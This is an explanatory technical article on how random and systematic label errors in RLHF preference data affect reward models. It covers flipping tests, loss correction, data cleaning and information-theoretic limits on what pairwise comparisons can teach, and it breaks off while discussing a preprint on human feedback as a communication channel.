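If a reward model falls short of its accuracy ceiling, its developer can buy more labels, but whether they help depends on the kind of error in the existing labels. Random errors have no consistent direction, so they average out over enough labels. More labels won't remove systematic error, because it pushes choices the same way every time.

### Why random flips average out

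Suppose careful raters would pick answer A with probability p, and slips then flip each label with probability e, whatever the two answers say. The recorded label favours A with probability:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the same option stays ahead as long as e is below one half. If p is 60% and a quarter of the labels flip, A still gets 55% of the votes.

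A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. With 100 error-free labels the margin of error is about ten points, just enough to tell 60% from 50%. Telling 55% from 50% needs a margin of five points, which takes 400 labels. For nearly even pairs, n noisy labels are worth about n(1 − 2e)² error-free ones:

| Share of labels that flip | What 1,000 labels are worth | Labels needed to make up for the flips |
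|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640 | 1.6 times as many |
| 25% | 250 | 4 times as many |
| 30% | 160 | 6 times as many |
| 40% | 40 | 25 times as many |
| 45% | 10 | 100 times as many |

The rule still matters when each pair gets only one label, because a reward model learns from what many pairs have in common. If answers that open with a direct reply win 52% of the time, the model can learn this weak pattern from thousands of pairs. Flipped labels raise the number of pairs it needs by the same factor.

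For lopsided pairs, the number of extra labels needed to offset noise depends on whether the developer wants to know which response is better or by how much. If careful raters would pick A 95% of the time and a quarter of labels flip, A gets 72.5% of the votes, and the majority of 25 labels still favors A about 99% of the time. But estimating the score gap as precisely as without the flips would take about 17 times as many labels.

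More labels also don't restore the size of the gap between two answers' reward scores, because the Bradley-Terry loss fits the recorded choices, including the flipped ones. With a quarter of labels flipped, adding labels brings the learned gap to 0.47 when the true gap is 1, and to 0.98 when it is 3. The learned gap can't settle above 1.1, because no answer can win more than 75% of the votes. The better answer still scores higher, but training pushes the policy towards it less strongly unless the developer also weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

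The flips also stop the gaps from adding up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 3. After the flips, these gaps shrink to 0.47, 0.80 and 0.98. The first two sum to 1.27 rather than 0.98, so a model with one score per answer can't fit all three.

### Why a shared habit survives

Suppose careful judgement would favour the shorter of two answers 55% of the time, but raters' habit of rewarding length lowers that share to 45%. With 100 labels, a developer would estimate the share at 45%, give or take ten points. Collecting 10,000 labels would narrow the margin to about one point, making the developer more certain of the wrong winner.

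With b for the bias, here 0.1, the expected squared error of the estimate is:

b² + p′(1 − p′)/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In this example the two terms are equal at about 25 labels, and no number of labels brings the typical error below ten points.

The same number of wrong labels can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on where the errors fall. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled at random, about 90% of labels still favour the better answer in every kind of pair. But if the shorter answer is better in only 150 of the pairs and all 100 errors fall there, two thirds of the labels in that group favour the longer, worse answer. A reward model that fits those labels learns to prefer longer answers in the cases where shorter ones are better.

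### Flipping labels on purpose

A developer can test how much random noise matters by flipping a known share of the training labels at random, retraining from the same starting model, and measuring accuracy and confidence on unaltered test labels. The test still works if some labels were already wrong at random, because the effects multiply. If a share e₀ was already wrong and the developer flips a further share e₁, the lead shrinks to (1 − 2e₀)(1 − 2e₁) times its noise-free size. By the rule for nearly even pairs, flipping 30% of the labels makes the dataset about as informative as one 16% of its size, whatever e₀ was. If accuracy hardly falls, more labels of the same kind probably won't raise it much.

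Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, ran this test on four public datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (which has AI-written labels), votes from Arena, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. Their reward models had at most 7 billion parameters and started from language models that are now several generations old. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept these shares of their best accuracy:

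| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Arena votes | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues concluded that all four datasets are "extremely noise invariant". That conclusion seems too strong, because random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model whose best accuracy was 65% would score 62% if it kept 95% of that accuracy, but only 51% if it kept 79%. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model may therefore have lost most of what it had learned from HH-RLHF.

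The flips also seem to have done more harm than the (1 − 2e)² rule predicts. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy from the whole dataset. If flipping 30% of labels had the same effect as shrinking the dataset to 16% of its size, the models should have kept roughly 95% of their accuracy, but they kept 79–93%. This may be because the rule understates the harm for lopsided pairs, or because a large network can memorize individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them.

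The models' confidence changed more consistently than their accuracy. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 for every model and dataset, as the formula for p′ implies. Accuracy doesn't reflect this shift because it depends only on which answer scored higher, so a developer who runs the test should also plot the predicted probabilities.

Calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual win rates, can mislead here because it can fall when labels get noisier. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 after 30% of labels were flipped. The model trained on the original labels was overconfident, and the flips made it more cautious. Shen and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts the average outcome has no calibration error, although it can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

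### Newer tests, and flips with a direction

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models to predict the strength of a preference as well as the winner. For their noise test they took HelpSteer2's ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, and replaced a share of them with random ones. A random rating is as likely to favour either answer, so replacing half the ratings shrinks the lead as much as flipping a quarter of them. The reward model, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored as follows:

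| Ratings replaced | Equivalent share of flips | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| All | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The decline is gradual until no real ratings are left. But the model trained entirely on random ratings scored 66.8% on RewardBench's reasoning section, more than the 61.9% of the model that had half its real ratings. In some of that section's pairs, the layout reveals the correct answer, so a reward model that happens to score one layout higher can do well on them. A developer who runs a flipping test on such a benchmark may mistake accuracy that comes from layout for something the model learned from the labels.

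Afsharrad and colleagues also report that accuracy barely changed under what they call systematic shift noise, even when it affected every rating. The name is misleading because each rating moved one step up or down with equal probability, so the errors had no consistent direction. A single step also can't reverse a preference. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie. The result shows that the method tolerates random mistakes about the strength of a preference, but it isn't evidence about systematic error. The RewardBench scores in this test ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% in no clear order, so chance could also explain part of the drop when 25% of ratings were random.

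Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, did test errors with a direction. They compared random flips with flips that depended on the answers' length and taught the model that shorter is better. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's preference data by three methods: direct preference optimization (DPO), a variant called Dr.DPO that is meant to withstand noisy labels, and their own method, GAPO. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the model's implied scores favoured the labelled winner:

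| Method and type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr.DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr.DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

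At a flip rate of 10%, random flips lower DPO's score by one point, while length-dependent flips lower it by 11.6 points, nearly all of its 13.3-point advantage over guessing. DPO's scores don't fall steadily as flips increase, so individual figures may be off by a few points, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference between the two kinds of flips.

Dr.DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips but did worse than DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20%. At 40%, it preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one. A plausible explanation is that noise-robust methods reduce the influence of labels that contradict what the model has learned. Many of those labels are mistakes when errors are random, but if errors follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern and the method can then discount the correct labels that contradict it.

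Random flips may also harm the finished model more than these accuracy figures suggest. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped at random and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and the score corrects for length. The win rate fell from 35.7% to 27.8% with GAPO, and from 32.1% to 25.1% with SimPO, another relative of DPO. In the other experiment, the same share of random flips had lowered GAPO's accuracy by only two points. The comparison is loose because the models and datasets differ, but a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss damage of this size.

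### Estimating noise without a true answer

To decide how many labels to buy, a developer also needs to know how much noise the data already contain. If every pair has one answer that careful raters would choose, and each label departs from it at random with probability e, then e is one minus the upper end of the range for the accuracy ceiling, with a for the agreement rate:

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

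An agreement rate of 73% implies that 16% of labels are wrong. Under the same assumptions, (1 − 2e)² equals 2a − 1, where e is the share of wrong labels and a is the agreement rate. This value is also kappa when both answers win equally often. Raw kappa can then be used to estimate how many error-free labels would be equally useful. At a kappa of 0.46, a model learns a weak clue about as well from a thousand labels as from 460 error-free ones.

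This estimate counts all disagreement as random label noise, so it is too high when raters really disagree. Mistakes that raters share make it too low. Having the same raters judge pairs again avoids the first problem, since the rate at which they repeat their choices can replace a in the formula. If raters agree with each other on 72% of pairs but repeat their own choices on 85%, the estimated share of wrong labels falls from 17% to 8% when the repeat rate is used.

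Most public datasets have neither repeats nor several labels per pair, so researchers turn to software that looks for suspicious labels. One such tool, Cleanlab, typically trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags those that a confident prediction contradicts. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used it on five datasets:

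| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP, from Reddit | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The 39% figure for HH-RLHF can't be a rate of random errors. If it were, even a perfect model would match only 61% of the labels. But Cho and colleagues trained models that matched up to 66.8%, and Meta's reward model matched 72.0% of the labels in the helpfulness data.

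More likely, the high and low figures measure different things. The three datasets with low figures include grades for single answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP contain only comparisons. Pan and colleagues work with a reward model that learns from single answers. Their 321,600 samples are about twice the number of pairs in HH-RLHF's training set, so they may have split each pair into two separate answers, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Cleanlab would then flag many good answers that had lost to better ones, even though the original comparisons were correct.

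The low figures can also mislead, because a model trained on the data learns to predict consistent errors, and the software then doesn't flag them. Pan and colleagues treat those datasets' labels as ground truth in their experiments because of the low figures, but a figure of 1.4% supports only the weaker claim that the labels are predictable.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the flipping test can reveal noise already in the labels. As more labels were flipped, predictions from models trained on HH-RLHF and the Arena votes moved towards 0.5 sooner than the others. The researchers read this as a sign that HH-RLHF started with noisier labels. But they found that the answers in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair. Similar answers often have similar true scores, so predictions for such pairs would be near 0.5 even if every label were right.

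### Correcting the loss

Once a developer has an estimate of e, the training loss can allow for it. Forward correction, a method from 2017 that Pan and colleagues include in their tests, works in four steps:

1. Estimate the flip rate e, for example from repeated judgements.
2. Let the reward model calculate p, the probability that a careful rater prefers A, with the usual Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Convert p into the probability that the recorded label says A: p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).
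4. Use −ln p′ as the loss if the label says A, and −ln(1 − p′) if it says B.

For example, suppose e is 20% and the reward model gives A a 95% chance, but the label is B. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.0, and the label pulls the two scores together with a strength of 0.95. With the correction, the predicted chance of a B label is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 23%. Because the correction treats the label as a probable mistake, the loss falls to 1.5 and the pull to 0.12, so the label still affects training, but much less.

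If A's true win rate is 95%, A wins 77% of the recorded votes. Ordinary training gives a score gap of 1.2, while corrected training can recover the true gap of 2.9. The correction restores the scale of the scores but not the information lost to the flips, so the developer still needs more labels to estimate the gap precisely.

The correction also depends on a good estimate of e, because overestimating the noise makes the model overconfident. With e set to 20%, the model can't predict that an answer will win more than 80% of the recorded votes. If the real flip rate is 10%, an answer that careful raters prefer 95% of the time wins 86% of them. The model's prediction can't reach 86%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores.

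Forward correction helped only a little in experiments by Pan and colleagues. They flipped 20% of the training labels and measured how much of the variation in the original test labels a reward model explained. On HelpSteer, the share rose from 8.7% with ordinary training to 11.6% with forward correction, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. Their own method, SelectiveRM, reached 30.8% on HelpSteer and 77.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

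SelectiveRM compares each label with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning and ignores the labels that fit worst. By default, it ignores as many labels as Cleanlab estimates are wrong. The method is meant for noise that varies from one example to the next, but Pan and colleagues describe flipping labels at fixed rates, one for positive labels and one for negative. The results are therefore good evidence of how it performs on noise that doesn't depend on an answer's content. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels follow a pattern that resembles a real preference. For example, if most raters reward length, the labels that fit worst will be the ones that favour a good short answer.

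### Removing or reversing suspect labels

The simplest way to clean preference data is to keep only the pairs on which raters agree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this on summaries and found that reward models were more accurate when their training pairs covered a range of agreement levels. Policies trained with those reward models also wrote better summaries. Pairs with high agreement have more reliable labels, but they tend to be easy and teach a reward model little.

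Choosing pairs whose answers look different does not reliably make a model more accurate. When Shen and colleagues trained models only on dissimilar pairs, the accuracy of their 350-million-parameter model often improved, but models with a billion or more parameters did about as well when trained on a random sample of the same size.

Other methods try to find the individual labels that are wrong. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the result using DPO, and had a separate reward model score the answers. Some methods flag a label if GPT-4o gives the rejected answer a higher score. Others train reward models on the dataset itself and flag the pairs with the smallest or most negative score gaps, or let a committee of six public reward models vote.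 The developer can then remove a flagged pair or reverse its label. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Score gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
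| Score gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee rejected gave the best average score on all four datasets. The five methods that reversed labels did worse than no cleaning in 17 of their 20 results.

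The (1 − 2e)² rule helps explain why reversing suspect labels is risky. When Cho and colleagues trained with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the labels were flipped in the fifth of pairs that GAPO weighted least. Low weight was therefore a real sign of a flipped label, but about 70% of the labels in that fifth were correct. Before any cleaning, 100 labels with 20% flips are worth 36 error-free ones. Removing the lowest-weighted fifth leaves 80 labels, 17.5% of them wrong, which are worth 34. Reversing that fifth instead leaves 100 labels, 28% of them wrong, which are worth only 19. Reversal helps only when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, and with a detector this weak even removal lowers the value. Giving suspect pairs slightly less weight, as GAPO does, is safer, and in this case the best possible weights would raise the value from 36 to 37.

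The committee's success is uncertain because reward models both selected the pairs to remove and scored the final answers. A bias shared by these models could raise the scores without any improvement that people would notice. Yeh and Li also used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of a model trained on uncleaned data, and the model trained on the majority-cleaned data won or tied in 65–77% of cases. This provides some independent support, though two equally good models would also score above 50% when ties are counted.

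The second doubt is whether the results are stable. The pairs removed by the unanimous rule are a subset of those removed by the majority rule. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the smaller set cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the larger set raised it to 8.48. Label quality alone seems unlikely to explain that pattern. A developer would be wise to repeat the training with different random seeds before concluding that a cleaning method improved the score.

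Committees and score gaps have the same weaknesses as noise-robust losses. They don't detect a habit that the committee shares with the raters, and they make a legitimate minority preference look like a mistake.

Detecting a systematic error takes judgements that don't share it. A developer who suspects that raters reward length can ask careful judges to decide a random sample of the training pairs again, then compare error rates between pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is. Suppose the original labels are wrong on 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. Forward correction can use both rates. With p now the probability that the longer answer is better, the probability that the label favours it is:

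p′ = 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p)

Correcting with a single average error rate would leave most of the bias in place. A hundred pairs from the second group would be enough to estimate the 40% to within about ten points, far fewer labels than it takes to average out heavy random noise. But the developer must already suspect that length biases the raters, and the correction won't remove any habit that the careful judges share with them.

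## Counting the information in a set of comparisons

Each comparison records only which answer won, so even labels without any systematic error contain limited information. The number of bits in a dataset's labels limits how much any reward model could learn from them, whatever the training method.

### Bits per comparison

Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, that nothing known beforehand suggests which, and that each label is right with probability q. Before the rater chooses, the developer is missing one full bit. Afterwards the developer knows the better answer with probability q. The uncertainty that remains is the average for a yes-or-no question, which information theorists call binary entropy:

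H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

The label supplies the difference:

information per comparison = 1 − H(q)

| Chance that the label is right | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 73% | 0.16 |
| 84% | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.92 |

When raters pick the better answer 73% of the time, each one-bit choice contains 0.16 bits of information about which answer is better and 0.84 bits of noise.

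If all disagreement comes from random errors that are equally common on every pair, an agreement rate of 73% means 84% of labels are right, so each comparison carries about 0.37 bits. A dataset of 50,000 comparisons then carries at most about 18,300 bits, or 2.3 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of about 400 words.

The figure is somewhat higher if raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which is the other extreme mix that gives this agreement rate. A label carries a full bit on a unanimous pair and none on an evenly split pair, so the average would be 0.46 of a bit, provided the developer could tell the two kinds of pair apart. The total would then be 23,000 bits instead of 18,300, which is still under three kilobytes.

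Feedback bandwidth is the number of bits of information that human feedback provides about the intended behaviour, per comparison or per hour of rater time. A rater who made 20 comparisons an hour with 84% accuracy would provide at most about 7 bits an hour.

### Why the real figure is lower

The limit of 0.37 of a bit applies when both answers were equally likely to be the better one. A label adds less if the developer could already guess the better answer. The information it adds is H(P) − H(q), where P is the chance that the label favours A, given everything known beforehand. When A is 90% likely to be the better answer, a label with 84% accuracy favours A 77% of the time and supplies 0.14 of a bit. When A is 99% likely to be better, the same label supplies 0.02 of a bit.

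Labels on similar pairs also provide overlapping information. The overlap is greatest when the labels are on the same pair. The first label carries 0.37 of a bit, an independent second label adds 0.21 and a third adds 0.14. Together they carry 0.71 bits, compared with the 1.10 bits that three labels on unrelated pairs could carry. Two pairs whose prompts differ only in a name and whose answers are similar provide about as much information as one pair that two people judged.

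Finally, the bits may be irrelevant to what a developer wants to know. Comparisons of two soup recipes, for example, provide no information about when a model should refuse a request. Systematic error has the same effect. If every rater always picks the longer answer, the labels carry no information about which answer is better beyond what the answers' lengths already provide.

### What 18,300 bits can specify

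Suppose a developer wants a model to make 100,000 yes-or-no choices in particular ways. The right answers are independent, each is equally likely to be yes or no, and the model starts with no knowledge of them. How many of the right answers can 50,000 comparisons determine?

Let D be the share of choices that the trained model gets wrong. Someone who has the model's answers only needs to find out where the model went wrong, and that uncertainty averages at most H(D) bits per choice. The model must therefore contain at least 1 − H(D) bits about each choice. All of that information came from the comparisons, so:

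100,000 × (1 − H(D)) ≤ 18,300

Dividing by 100,000 gives 1 − H(D) ≤ 0.183, so H(D) is at least 0.817. The smallest possible D is therefore 25.4%, which means at least a quarter of the model's choices will be wrong, compared with half if it guessed. This is a simple case of rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that Claude Shannon founded to work out the fewest bits needed to describe something to within a given error.

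The limit is hard to reach in practice. The obvious approach is to have raters judge 50,000 of the choices once each and let the model guess the rest. The model then gets 16% of the judged choices and 50% of the others wrong, or 33% overall. Getting down to 25% would require comparisons whose correct winner depended on many choices at once, as in an error-correcting code, and raters could hardly judge such pairs. The table compares the limit with the obvious approach for different numbers of comparisons. Above 100,000, the obvious approach is to have raters judge each choice several times and go with the majority.

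| Comparisons | Bits per choice | Lowest possible share wrong | Share wrong when raters judge choices one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 39% | 47% |
| 50,000 | 0.18 | 25% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 16% | 16% |
| 300,000 | 1.10 | 0% | 7% |
| 500,000 | 1.83 | 0% | 3% |

This example understates what comparisons can teach in real training, mainly because it assumes the choices are independent. If all 100,000 choices followed from 1,000 rules, the developer would need only 1,000 bits. The 50,000 comparisons could then supply 50 labels for each rule, and the majority of 50 labels that are each 84% accurate is almost never wrong.

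The assumption of no prior knowledge is just as unrealistic, since pretraining already gives a language model a lot of information about how people like their questions answered. The example also counts all mistakes equally, although a developer would accept errors on trivial choices to avoid them on important ones. It also limits feedback to choices between two answers, when rankings and written corrections can carry more information.

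The example is optimistic in assuming that every comparison carries its full 0.37 of a bit about the choices that matter. Even so, 50,000 comparisons supply at most 18,300 bits, which can't specify a large amount of unrelated detail. That many comparisons may still be enough for a real model, but whatever it gets right beyond those bits must come from regularities that connect the cases or from earlier training.

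### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models rely on such regularities, because one set of weights determines the score of every answer. In the simplest version, the developer describes each answer with d numbers, or features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The raters' labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the task is to estimate the weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how fast the error falls. If the comparisons cover all the features, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

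error in the weights ≤ C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. For a fixed δ, the error is of order √(d/n). Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and a reward with twice as many features needs about twice as many comparisons for the same error. Because the result leaves C unspecified, a developer can use it to estimate how the required number of comparisons grows, but not whether 50,000 are enough.

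The remaining quantity, γ, depends on how far apart scores can be. It is 0.20 when the largest possible score is 1 and 0.05 when it is 3, so the wider range multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about 19. The number rises because easy pairs, whose scores are far apart, provide little information. The factor of 19 is a worst case, and the increase would be smaller for a dataset with many close pairs.

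The square root also explains why real datasets fall short of the limit in bits. Halving the error in a weight takes one more bit of information about it, so halving the error in 1,000 weights takes about 1,000 bits. Since error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, a developer with 50,000 comparisons would need 150,000 more to do this. Each new comparison would supply about 0.007 of a bit on average, far below the maximum of 0.37, because the reward model can already predict most of what a new label would reveal and the rest is mostly noise.

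Zhu and colleagues keep the reward model's features fixed and estimate only the final layer of weights. Developers usually train the rest of the network as well, which leaves the number of features without a clear value, so the formula is only a guide to the direction of each effect.

### Why coverage matters

The error depends on more than the number of comparisons, because each comparison only provides information about the features on which its two answers differ. If both answers in every training pair used the same formatting, the labels could not show how much raters care about formatting, no matter how many were collected. A reward model trained on those pairs could be accurate on similar pairs, but its training would give it no basis for scoring a policy that starts using bullet points.

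For this reason, Zhu and colleagues multiply the error in the weights by a coverage factor when they bound how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. The factor is small when the compared answers differ in the same ways as the best policy's answers, and it grows without limit when the data contain no information about those answers.

They also construct a case with only four possible answers in which ordinary training fails for any n greater than 1. The policy that picks the answer with the highest fitted score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. A single chance vote can cause this kind of failure. If a poor answer appears in only one comparison, against the best answer, and wins by accident, the fitted scores rank it first, and thousands of further comparisons between other answers do not correct the mistake.

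Their remedy is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each score, so that a barely tested answer isn't chosen because of a lucky score. In the same four-answer case, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model works similarly, because it keeps the policy near answers like those that raters have judged. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the shortfall below order √(d/n) times the coverage factor. This limit falls towards zero as labels accumulate, so under the linear model only the labelling budget limits how precisely a developer can learn the reward.

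Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measured coverage on real datasets. Their measure, connectivity, looks for two scoring rules that disagree about the test answers but make almost the same predictions on the training pairs. If such rules exist, connectivity is low and the data can't settle which is right. The researchers took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and trained a linear reward on fixed features from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They tested every model on UltraFeedback pairs, which an existing reward model had relabelled:

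| Training data | Learned margin between answers | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight percentage points across the four datasets, even with equal numbers of comparisons. SHP did better than the two datasets that emphasise safety, although its learned margins were smaller. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its coverage of general questions like those in UltraFeedback. This is plausible, but four datasets can't establish it, because they also differ in label noise and in who supplied the labels. Connectivity also doesn't predict the order of the bottom two, though their accuracies are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

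Their simulations isolate the effects better because the researchers knew the true scores and varied only which items they compared. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high. Connectivity was low when the losing items were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. Choosing better pairs helped when the true scores were well separated, but not when they were so close that noise hid the differences.

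One of the simulations also produced an error that more comparisons can't remove. Pukdee and colleagues generated preferences that no single score per item could explain, then fitted the Bradley-Terry model anyway. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win rates were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the Bradley-Terry model was correct. The scores had converged to the best approximation that one score per item allows. The limit comes from the reward model's form, so a more flexible model could overcome it with the same labels.

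### Sorting with noisy comparisons

A list of k answers can be ordered from worst to best in k! ways (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), so finding the right order takes log₂(k!) bits, or about 525 bits for 100 answers. A comparison that is right 84% of the time supplies at most 0.366 of a bit, so sorting 100 answers takes at least 525 / 0.366, or about 1,435, comparisons. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022) proved in *Noisy Sorting Capacity* that this division gives a valid lower limit even for a method that chooses each pair based on all earlier results.

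The actual requirement is somewhat higher. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact rate for long lists when each label is wrong with probability e and repeated labels are independent:

comparisons needed ≈ [1 / (1 − H(e)) + 1 / ((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e))] × k log₂ k

The term 1 / (1 − H(e)) covers the comparisons needed to obtain the information, and the other term covers those needed to check the order. A sorted list is correct only if every neighbouring pair is in the right order, and with thousands of such pairs, each needs enough votes to make even one mistake in the list unlikely. With 16% errors, obtaining the information takes 2.73 × k log₂ k comparisons and checking adds 0.61 × k log₂ k, so the bit count alone understates the requirement by almost a fifth.

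Asking about every pair the same fixed number of times doesn't work for long lists, because the majority vote on some pair will eventually be wrong. Gu and Xu therefore place most items roughly, using few comparisons, and repeat comparisons only for items that end up close together.

These results assume that raters compare adjacent answers in the list as accurately as answers at opposite ends. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with scores 0.1 apart split the vote 52.5 to 47.5, and each label provides about 0.002 bits of information about their order. It takes about 1,600 labels to distinguish that split from an even one. Developers rarely need to do so, because a policy that confuses two answers of nearly equal quality performs almost as well.

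Whether errors are independent matters more. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, studied errors that persist, so that comparing the same two items again always gives the same result, right or wrong. In that case no method can reliably sort a long list, even if it compares every possible pair.

When two answers are next to each other in the true order, every other answer is either above both or below both, so comparisons with other answers can't reveal which of the two is higher. Only a direct comparison can, and if it has a persistent error, repeating it gives the same wrong result. With 100 answers and persistent errors in 16% of comparisons, any ranking method will put at least about 16 of the 99 neighbouring pairs in the wrong order on average.

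However, persistent errors move items only a short distance from their true positions in the ranking. Braverman and Mossel's *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2007) showed that the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons is close to the true one. For error rates below 25%, Geissmann and colleagues give a fast method that very probably leaves no item more than a constant multiple of log k places from its true position, and they prove that no method can achieve a bound that grows more slowly with k. A developer facing persistent errors can still separate good answers from bad ones by comparing each with many others, but gains nothing from asking about the same pair again.

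Persistent errors arise when a misleading answer fools every rater, or when a rater repeats a mistake they made after careful thought. These sorting results still assume that a mistake on one pair doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. That assumption fails if raters share a preference for long answers, which can move all the long answers up the list.

### The claim that labels alone cannot cross a bound

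*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, claims that human feedback has a more general limit. It treats the person who gives feedback as a communication channel with two stages. The person wants something (U), forms an internal judgement (H), and then expresses that judgement as feedback (Y). Both stages can lose information. A rater who skims a long proof loses some when forming the judgement, and a rater with a detailed opinion who can only click on A or B loses some when expressing it.

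Each stage has a capacity, the largest number of bits that can get through it. The feedback can't contain more information about what the person wants than the smaller of the two capacities. When comparisons are 84% accurate, that capacity, C, is about 0.37 bits per comparison.

Cao then applies Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from limited evidence. Suppose the person wants one of M equally likely targets, so that identifying the right one takes log₂ M bits. If the evidence supplies I bits, then log₂ M − I bits are still missing. Learning whether a guess is right supplies at most one bit, and only when the guess is wrong does anyone need up to log₂ M more. So the missing information is at most 1 + (chance of error) × log₂ M, which rearranges to:

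chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Suppose a developer has in mind one of 1,024 possible rules about when a model should refuse. Identifying the rule takes 10 bits. One comparison supplies at most 0.37 bits, so the chance of picking the wrong rule after one comparison is at least 1 − 1.37/10, or about 86%.

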